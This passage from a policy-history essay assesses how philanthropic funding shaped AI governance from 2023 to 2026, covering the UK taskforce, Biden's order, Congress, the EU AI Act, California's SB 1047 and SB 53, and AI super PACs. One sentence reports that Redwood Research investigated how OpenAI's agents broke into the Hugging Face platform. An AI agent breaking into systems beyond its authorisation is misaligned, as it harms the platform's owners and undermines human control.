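The practical details were much less developed. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", and his staff had to work out what that meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and relations became strained. Officials privately conceded that they should never have asked, because they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The companies eventually agreed not to log the government's tests, and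 the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. If somebody had already written down what kinds of access a government tester needs, officials might have avoided the dispute.

Staff were even scarcer than plans. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. He wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that the department housing it had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had interrupted his PhD to join in April. One junior specialist in the right office evidently made a large difference. Rajkumar went on to co-found the institute and co-create the summit, according to *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a short biography from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

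Hogarth measured the team's growth by adding up its members' years of experience in frontier AI. The total went from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure somewhat overstates the taskforce's growth, since one senior professor can add more years than several recent graduates. But the growth was real, and by the spring of 2024 the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

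Some of the recruits came from groups that Open Philanthropy had supported for years. Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in October, had been an early member of GovAI. Other researchers had worked at the Center for AI Safety, at Redwood Research, which studies technical safety, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, all of which Open Philanthropy had funded. Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

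By 30 October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. At least three of them (the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and RAND) had received Open Philanthropy grants before 2023. Others, such as the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, were ordinary businesses. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also thanked people who had helped without being asked. Researchers it hardly knew had told their friends to apply and used up goodwill with company leaders on its behalf. Years of grants for training and conferences had helped to create a community that already cared about the subject.

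Philanthropy had much less to do with the decision to build the institute. Sunak, Clifford and Hogarth had made their careers outside philanthropy, and the government put in £100 million (about $127 million), well over the $72 million in AI grants that Open Philanthropy listed for 2022. Once ministers were interested, the institute had enough money but was short of people.

### The executive order

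The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt with much more than catastrophe. It opened with fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. Section 4 was closest to the funders' concerns. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

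Several of the order's ideas came from earlier government work. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology finished a framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had requested in a law passed two years earlier. The idea of regulating AI through computing hardware was also familiar from the export controls of October 2022.

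Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, developed the administration's AI strategy. That spring he met Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist turned critic of the technology industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Barack Obama also helped draft the executive order, according to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Neither Harris nor Obama was part of the small field that Open Philanthropy had built.

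RAND was closer to that field. Jason Matheny, who had left the White House to run it, said shortly before the signing that RAND had helped with the draft. A spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while *Politico* reported a larger role. These accounts appear in a letter to Matheny from the leading Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), who thought RAND had played an outsized part, especially in section 4. Both sides accept that RAND contributed something, but the senator, who disliked the order, had reason to exaggerate RAND's influence, and RAND, under attack, had reason to play it down.

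RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to reporting relayed by VentureBeat. That money could have done little to prepare RAND for an executive order that Biden signed the same year. It mattered more that Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott had worked together at the White House and knew how to get a proposal into an official document. Open Philanthropy's earlier support for Matheny at CSET contributed to this, but both men also had years of experience in government research.

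The order came almost five years after the first CSET grant in January 2019 and about six months after the first White House meetings. The difference between those periods is the best argument for early field-building, though that argument depends on Matheny, whom many employers would have wanted anyway.

### Congress

Members of Congress had many people to consult about AI in 2023, and anyone worried about catastrophe had to compete with them for attention. Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington* reported that almost 50 researchers, advocates, officials and executives appeared at hearings and briefings between May and August, and that hundreds of other meetings took place in private. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* reported that Schumer's team spoke to at least 100 people before he presented a legislative framework in June. The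 first Insight Forum included technology executives, civil rights groups, unions and people from the creative industries, according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023).

Many of the legislative ideas were older than ChatGPT, but they came from debates about privacy and online platforms. On the day of Altman's testimony, Axios (2023) suggested that a data privacy bill awaiting reintroduction could provide the basic structure for national AI rules. The bill would have required companies to assess an algorithm's effects and reduce its harms before using it. Altman's proposal for a licensing agency also revived an old idea. Lenhart (2023) explains in a running list of bills that members of Congress had proposed new agencies to oversee data because they thought Congress was too slow and lacked the expertise.

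The senior staff had been in Congress for years. Michael Kuiken, Schumer's national security adviser, and Jon Cardinal, his economic policy director, were central to the effort to write an AI law. Kuiken had held his job for more than six years and had spent over twelve on the staff of the Armed Services Committee, according to another Axios (2023) report. Some of their colleagues were still learning the basics. That August, 28 congressional staff members attended a three-day AI workshop at Stanford, as Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) records.

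Open Philanthropy had helped to staff this effort at a lower level by paying fellows' salaries, as a *Politico* investigation reported that October (summarised in Lazzaro 2023). CSET also took part through its director, Dewey Murdick, who testified in June. But when asked about proposals for licensing and a new agency, which some feared would slow American companies, Murdick warned against letting authoritarian rivals get ahead. Two months earlier, Muehlhauser had proposed licensing large clusters of chips. Philanthropy had funded experts who disagreed with one another, so they gave Congress different advice when the opportunity came.

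The opportunity did not last long. In February 2024 John Beezer, a senior adviser to the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told a conference that a position paper from Schumer could be the "starting gun" for legislation within weeks. Axios (2024) noted that lawmakers had only a short time to act before the elections took their attention. The Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap in May, listing areas of consensus and encouraging committees to keep working on them. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law.

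### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before the surge. The draft regulated AI according to its use. It set strict rules for systems that screen job applicants, for example, but no special rules for models that companies could adapt to hundreds of purposes.

Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, soon began arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose systems. The EU's governments included some provisions for such systems in the common position they adopted on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released only a week earlier, so they must have drafted the provisions before its release. The Parliament went further in June 2023.

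The most difficult negotiations came at the end, in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and suggested codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had young AI companies they wanted to protect. The final agreement required all providers of general-purpose models to publish some information about them, and placed further duties on providers whose models posed a systemic risk. A model was presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold.

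EU officials, national diplomats and parliamentary staff wrote the text. A few outside advocates did most to raise the subject, and the Future of Life Institute had large donors other than Open Philanthropy. Only $0.4 million of Open Philanthropy's governance grants in 2022 went to an organisation in continental Europe. Europe is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's own preparation was valuable, though it does show that a few advocates could get an idea into a major law if they started early enough.

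The rules also needed technical work that hardly anyone had done. *Position* (2024), a research paper on what AI regulation requires from computer scientists, gives examples from the EU, the United States and China of requirements introduced before there were adequate methods for meeting or enforcing them. The same small group of specialists was helping several governments. Rajkumar, for example, was once the British department's only frontier AI researcher and later became a vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

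### How many people worked on AI governance

The usual estimate is that about 100 people worked on AI governance and strategy in 2022, which was also Aird's figure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a similar figure for everyone working on AI safety outside technical research, and about 300 for technical work. Three other estimates from the end of 2022, based on a database of organisations and on adjusted versions of earlier counts, put governance and strategy at about 80, 100 and 150 people. Their margins of error together spanned roughly 40 to 360 people.

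*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 500 people were doing non-technical AI safety work in 2025. The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess at how many people worked full-time on the subject, based on its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. CSET counts for only 20 people, although it had more than 50 full-time staff in 2021, presumably because much of its work is on other subjects.

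The apparent growth from 100 to 500 is unreliable because the two totals come from different lists of organisations. The 2025 list shows where the growth probably came from.

| Organisations on the 2025 list | Estimated staff in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Founded by 2022 | 299 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 190 |
| of which UK, EU and US government bodies | 85 |

The older organisations include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which dates from 2000, although the list puts its non-technical work under 2024. If the older organisations have grown since 2022 and the list is complete, they had at most 299 people that year. But the list is almost certainly incomplete. One reader pointed out that estimates for past years keep rising as the author discovers people who were already working on AI safety. A reasonable guess for 2022 is therefore 100 to 300 people worldwide, depending on how strictly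 one defines the field.

Google Scholar gives another rough measure of growth. In 2022, 45 researchers had labelled their profiles "AI governance", and by 2025 more than 300 had. Some had probably been doing similar research already and adopted the label when it became fashionable.

By any of these counts, the field was tiny for the amount of work that arrived in 2023. Schumer's team alone consulted about as many people as were in the entire field by the lowest estimates.

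### The case that the field was ready

Berger wrote in March 2024 that public interest in AI had surprised Open Philanthropy, but the technical progress behind it had not. He said many grantees had worked on the subject for years and were "well-prepared" to take part in the policy debate. He named the extinction statement, the British summit, the executive order and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, where American and Chinese scientists met to discuss the risks. He thought that without Open Philanthropy's earlier work, fewer people with AI experience could have helped and policymakers would have acted more slowly.

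The records of the British taskforce and the White House partly support this. Former grantees and their colleagues filled technical jobs within weeks, RAND had recommendations when the White House wanted them, and ARC Evals knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A field of perhaps two hundred people contributed to both of the fastest government responses.

But Berger was judging his own organisation's grants, and he chose the examples. He left out Congress, which passed nothing, and the EU, where other donors had paid for much of the advocacy. He also didn't explain how much any grantee had contributed or who would have done the work instead. Sunak might have held a summit without the Center for AI Safety, and Biden was going to issue some kind of order whatever RAND recommended.

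Critics of Open Philanthropy also said its grantees had great influence, but this does little to confirm Berger's account, because a journalist exposing a billionaire's network has as much reason to find it powerful as a funder has to find its grants effective. The taskforce's progress reports are better evidence, since Hogarth had no need to please Open Philanthropy. But he was writing partly to recruit staff, which gave him a reason to praise the people who had already joined.

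### The case that it was not

Hogarth's reports also best describe what was missing. In the October report, he wrote that the taskforce's "hardest challenge" had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. The problem has persisted. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the institute could earn at most £145,000 a year in 2026, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute had about 100 employees by then.

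Testing was the best-prepared part of the field, but its methods were immature too. Governments wanted tests that could both identify dangers and show that a model was safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME in early 2025 that its tests could do only the first.

Specialists in catastrophic risk had also drafted few laws. Congressional staff usually want a short draft they can edit, but Aird's team was still assembling a simple list of possible US policies in mid-2023. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* features two members of the Center for AI Policy, a new group that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws. They had met more than 50 staff members and were still drafting a model bill. Lenhart's list shows that Congress had plenty of other AI bills, but it lacked bills about the risks that worried these funders, and the groups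 they had supported were not ready to supply them.

There were few people to promote such bills in any case. By the 2025 staff estimates, 79 people work at advocacy organisations, but only 38 of them are at groups that existed by the end of 2022. The rest are at groups that started during or after the surge, such as Pause AI and ControlAI. Eighteen of the 38 are at The Future Society, which also does research, and five are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the list counts as an advocacy group only from 2024. The shortage had a lot to do with funders' deliberate preference for research and training over campaigns. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's director, later said that the field's traditional donors would not support the center's work on Congress.

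The field was also concentrated in Washington, which had CSET, RAND and the fellowships, and in Britain, which had GovAI and others. It had only a few specialists in Brussels when EU legislators were writing the most detailed AI law of the period.

Open Philanthropy's leaders have since conceded much of this. Berger and Oehlsen described a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck" and contrasted AI safety with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. They were urging new donors to give, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, just as Berger had a reason in 2024 to stress how well earlier grants had worked. Both statements can be true, since the people working in the field in 2023 were often well prepared but there were far too few of them.

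### What earlier money could have changed

Draft laws would have been the cheapest gap to fill. Ten lawyers working for three years at $200,000 each would have cost $6 million, less than Open Philanthropy spent in 2022 on a coworking space in Harvard Square. Open Philanthropy could have paid them to write a strict licensing bill, a milder reporting requirement and perhaps a case against both, without deciding in advance which to support. Uncertainty about whether a bill would help or harm was a reason not to campaign for it, but a much weaker reason not to have it written. Some of the drafts would have become outdated, since lawyers working in 2020 could not have known which kinds of model would matter most. But many parts of a bill, such as who can inspect a company and what happens if it lies, change slowly.

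Funders could also have supported more advocates in Brussels. The Commission published its proposal three months before Muehlhauser described unclear goals as a bottleneck, and European officials spent the next two and a half years discussing it. Funders could have seen this law coming without predicting ChatGPT. They had reason to be cautious, because Muehlhauser had cited stricter European regulation as an example of a policy whose net effect could be good or bad. Still, a few neutral experts could have helped officials understand general-purpose models without pushing for the strictest rules.

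Technical staff would have been harder to provide. Open Philanthropy could have opened a British version of its technology fellowship in 2021, and Rajkumar's record suggests that even three or four fellows might have mattered. But it could not have matched AI companies' salaries for hundreds of people, and philanthropists who pay government staff invite questions about whom those staff serve. Funding for testing would also have been limited in what it could achieve, because researchers learn to test for dangerous abilities by studying models that have some, and until about 2022 there were few such models and companies controlled access to them.

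Funders could do little to create political will. Even a perfect bill would have attracted little interest in Congress in 2021. By 2023 lawmakers were interested, but they disagreed about licensing, feared losing ground to China and had an election approaching. Earlier grants could have improved the proposals lawmakers considered but could not have produced a majority. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* goes further, arguing that good safety practices already exist and that governments do not enforce them because most influential policymakers don't believe the problem is serious.

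Money can influence what policymakers believe, though, as the extinction statement showed. A similar statement in 2021 would have had fewer famous signatures, since Hinton still worked at Google and the public had not yet used a chatbot that could write essays. It might have attracted little attention, or led to the bad early regulation that Karnofsky feared. The funders had reasonable grounds to keep quiet then, but as a result they had little experience of persuading the public or Congress by 2023.

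## What followed when funding and advocacy grew

Funders had feared that backing AI policy too early might lead governments to regulate too soon or badly, make AI a partisan issue, discredit people who warned about it, and push developers to race harder. From late 2023, Open Philanthropy gave more for governance and other groups began to campaign openly for laws, so the next three years give some idea of what the caution had avoided. The test is imperfect because AI companies also became far richer in this period and the public far more worried, and either change could have caused the same harms without philanthropic funding.

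### Press scrutiny of the donors

On 13 October 2023, *Politico* published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

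Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that these experts would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. She also thought only a few large companies could meet the requirements of a licensing system. Tim Stretton, who worked for a watchdog group, objected to fellows handling any issue on which their funder wanted a particular policy. The article also listed ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Jason Matheny, whose think tank, RAND, received Open Philanthropy grants, had just joined a trust connected with Anthropic.

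Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that many of the organization's grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe and that nobody involved was acting for profit. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropic work. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI or direct them to particular offices.

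These replies answered the charge of greed better than the charge of secrecy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also wanted a range of views. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND had circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had already shown to about 40 congressional staff members, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished. Such discretion is common in Washington, but it looked bad in print. Four days later Lazzaro wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Some funders had avoided publicity partly to protect their credibility, but doing so gave reporters something to expose.

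Lasting damage is hard to find. A week after the article, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had opened in Washington in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism. Horizon kept growing, though RAND had to answer a hostile letter from a senator. Congress did not pass a licensing law, but it had other reasons. Even Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners".

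The criticism returned in September 2026, this time from different critics. Most of the critics in 2023 were academics and ethics experts, and the academics wanted stricter rules for existing AI. On Fox News, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) described an alleged campaign of "doomerism" and Coefficient Giving's plan to spend $1 billion. Two days later, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration was also attacking effective altruism, though critics called this a distraction from the public's growing worries.

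The financial ties have become harder to dismiss since 2023. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how much of the field's future money depends on two stock market listings. Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies can still fund scrutiny of those companies. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But a grantee that criticised Anthropic as severely would be a better test of donors' willingness to fund such scrutiny.

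Advocates also lost some credibility because they had little evidence to show. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, and he told Politico that being scared was not enough to legislate and that lawmakers needed to know what threat or harm they were trying to stop. Philanthropy had helped raise the alarm in 2023, before researchers could demonstrate much of the danger.

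The feared loss of credibility occurred but was limited. The funders contributed to it by letting one donor pay for so much without explaining the arrangement well. Starting earlier would have made the network larger by 2023 and the exposé more dramatic, but it would also have given the fellows time to earn their own reputations. Fuller disclosure and more donors would have helped whenever the funding began.

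### California's first bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to impose safety rules on developers of the most advanced models. Its sponsors included the youth group Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy had helped to build the center with a $5.2 million grant in late 2022, more than a year before the bill.

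The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in California's congressional delegation. Many researchers who publish their models openly also opposed it because they feared the state would hold them responsible for what strangers did with modified copies.

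Wiener weakened the bill several times. He limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train, dropped a proposed state agency and reduced the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting.

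Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2022. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener put these ideas into a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

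| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers with models above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
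| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Usually report within 15 days |
| Penalties | Could rise with the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

### What the failed bill did

Efforts to regulate continued after the veto. Newsom's experts would probably not have met in 2024 without SB 1047, and the fight over it showed which duties companies would tolerate. Anthropic supported SB 53. Berger and Oehlsen, describing Open Philanthropy's approach, list SB 53 among examples of policy work they considered valuable, although they say they are sceptical of regulation that does little about the worst risks. By July 2026, several states had passed laws requiring more transparency from AI developers.

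In March 2025 Berger wrote that the bill's original version had also mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents of AI safety regulation. He thought that opposition from advocates of open models had been damaging too. Those opponents had read the first draft, and the later amendments did not win all of them back.

Funding model legislation before 2023 might have prevented some of this, because developers of open models could have raised the problem of modified copies before Senator Wiener introduced his bill. He could then have started with something closer to the version that the legislature passed, or even to SB 53. Earlier drafting might have kept some of the movement's academic allies, but the bill might still have failed, because the companies would have opposed a bill that made them liable for catastrophes.

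SB 1047 seems to have done both good and harm. The good is easier to trace, because SB 53 has the same author, the same computing threshold and some of the same duties. The harm is that SB 1047 made some people hostile whom a more careful draft might not have alarmed, and nobody has counted how many.

### Rules that came late rather than early

Federal policy in the United States turned against regulating AI, although Karnofsky had feared in 2016 that publicity would lead governments to regulate too early. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress spent more effort on stopping state rules than on writing national ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about AI, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, after Republicans who wanted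 to protect children and musicians from AI joined the Democrats. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

SB 1047 cannot be the only reason for these efforts, because the ban would also have blocked state laws on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination, which had little to do with catastrophic risk or Open Philanthropy. Still, laws on advanced models were among those the largest companies most wanted to avoid.

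On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI). The accord's commitments are voluntary, whereas SB 1047 would have made outside audits compulsory. Requiring such audits was not premature by 2024, since almost every specialist in GovAI's early 2023 survey had wanted companies to let outsiders audit their models.

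The harm that funders feared from strict American regulation has not occurred, largely because no such regulation has passed. SB 53 is too mild to test whether tougher rules would drive developers abroad. Earlier spending might have brought a stricter law, for better or worse, but SB 1047 failed at a time of intense public interest, which suggests that such a law would have had even less chance in 2020.

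### Political money

Industry had begun to organise before the veto. In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign in Washington, led by IBM and Meta, that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in AI launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, followed within months.

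| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, $40 million; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Funds | About $100 million at launch | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 |
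| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic's money went to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network. Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use the money to influence elections, but funding for public education can free other donations for campaigns. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of that sum had arrived in ten days. The organisers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favoured regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reported that leading AI figures and companies gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections.

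The largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his candidacy according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, or about $23 million based on the figures in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That is nearly as much as Open Philanthropy granted for AI governance in all of 2022. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether Democratic voters wanted regulation.

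After that, the industry's money had less visible effect. Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). AI committees on all sides spent only $79 million on congressional races, and by late October 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a seat was $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

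Public First's record was mixed. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts Colorado as a success, where the network spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help a Republican win his primary, but he lost in November. Democrats won control of Congress, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI money from a good year for their party.

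In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But major AI companies' spending on lobbying jumped in the third quarter of the year, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

### Whether advocates provoked the opposition

Berger admitted in March 2025 that he "didn't predict this degree of countermobilization" against AI safety. He found some of the opposition easy to explain, because investment in AI had grown and no large public harm had yet borne out the warnings. He also wondered whether advocates had overstepped or could have prepared better for a more hostile debate.

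Karnofsky and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had worried about hostile AI researchers, partisan politicians and annoyed officials, but they wrote much less about investors with billions of dollars at stake. Berger and Oehlsen later connected the "well-financed opposition" to AI's economic importance. Spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 level, and by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion.

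Cryptocurrency companies built a super PAC called Fairshake, which opposed candidates who favoured strict rules and supported friendly ones in both parties. Crypto committees spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. They were responding to ordinary financial regulation, not to a campaign by philanthropists worried about human extinction. Leading the Future copied their method. With so much at stake, the AI industry would probably have organised against any serious attempt to regulate it, whoever was behind the attempt.

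Advocates still affected whom the industry attacked. Leading the Future's most expensive fight was against Bores, who wrote a law on advanced models. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says one of the network's aims is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Without SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, the network would have had fewer such lawmakers to punish and perhaps less reason to start when it did. Commercial stakes, though, explain most of the opposition's size.

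One disadvantage of waiting for strategic clarity was that funders entered the political fight after their opponents had become rich. Before 2023, a few million dollars could pay for much of the expert advice on AI available to a legislature, and Andreessen Horowitz had no comparable AI fund to oppose it. By 2026, a single primary cost more than $20 million. American tax law forbids charitable foundations to support candidates, so earlier funders could not have bought elections at the lower price. But they could have paid for policy drafts, contacts and public education, which take years to produce and which a richer opponent cannot quickly undo.

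### Party lines

AI did become more partisan, though less than many other issues in American politics. In September 2026 *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress from 1, for sceptics of AI, to 5, for boosters. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports mixed results across the parties overall, except on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

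Data centres were a minor part of the funders' agenda. People oppose them mostly because of their effects on the environment and local life. On election day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats. Philanthropists who spent a decade on extinction risks did little to create this dispute and would have had trouble preventing it.

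Campaign money was also less partisan than it looks. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that the AI committees spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. But the money for and against Bores presumably all counts as helping a Democrat, because both leading candidates were Democrats. Without that race, the two totals are almost equal. The groups sceptical of AI, however, spent $9 million against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats.

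Philanthropy did more to make AI safety itself look partisan. CSET's best-known researchers had joined the Biden administration, RAND had helped with Biden's executive order, and Moskovitz was a major Democratic donor, so Republicans could easily treat AI safety as a Democratic project. This was partly bad luck, since a Democrat was president when officials wanted advice. Berger and Oehlsen wanted the work to remain bipartisan, and Public First has one super PAC for each party. In July 2026 its non-profit began a $15 million effort to win over conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

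A similar project before 2023 would have been cheaper and might have worked better, because few Republicans had yet taken a position on advanced AI. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests that many of them were still open to state regulation in 2025. Campaigns for strict laws before 2023 could have had the opposite effect. The fear of polarisation was therefore a reason to choose projects and grantees carefully, but not to avoid politics altogether.

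### Racing

Companies and governments competed harder to build powerful AI after 2023. Most of the pressure came from ChatGPT's commercial success and from rivalry with China, neither of which depended on grants for policy work. The clearest ways these donors might have sped up AI were two earlier decisions, the $30 million grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's private investment in Anthropic as part of a $124 million funding round in 2021. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers, so that investment may have mattered more than the grant, unless other investors would have replaced his money. The governance team had been most cautious about campaigning for AI laws, and neither the grant nor the investment involved that.

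Advocacy has also added to the rivalry, though less directly. To win support from both parties, people who want safety rules often argue that these rules would help the United States stay ahead of China. Anthropic called for stricter oversight of developers while supporting tighter export controls, and warned that America's lead was tenuous. Chris Stewart, a co-founder of Public First Action, said in a press release quoted by Axios that keeping the most advanced technology from China was not a partisan issue. Berger and Oehlsen themselves called it very important for democracies to keep their advantage over authoritarian countries. In October 2025, Dario Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, in which he stressed how much he agreed with Vice President Vance.

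This argument may be correct, and it may be the only one that many senators will accept. But using it makes it harder to persuade the same senators later that American companies should slow down, or that the United States should negotiate limits with China. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly to counter a fixation on technological superiority. Earlier spending on policy would probably also have relied on national security arguments, as CSET did from 2019, so it could have strengthened the case for racing. Grants for contacts between American and Chinese scientists carried less of that risk and could have begun well before the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in 2023.

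## How philanthropy acted under similar uncertainty elsewhere

Forty years before the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, the Carnegie Corporation of New York began paying for American and Soviet specialists to work together on avoiding nuclear war. Some of those specialists later helped write the Nunn-Lugar Act, which Muehlhauser uses as his example of what governing a technology can achieve. Climate funders pledged more than $1 billion to carry out a detailed plan, but the plan's central bill never passed the US Senate. Open Philanthropy spent four years deciding whether to work seriously on lead poisoning. A separate group of donors began funding AI ethics in 2017, while Open Philanthropy was still struggling to find people who understood AI strategy.

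### Nuclear security

Carnegie Corporation of New York started its Avoiding Nuclear War programme in 1983 to fill gaps in knowledge about nuclear policy and the US-Soviet relationship, according to its *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012). The money went to arms control research, American research centres and joint projects with Soviet scholars.

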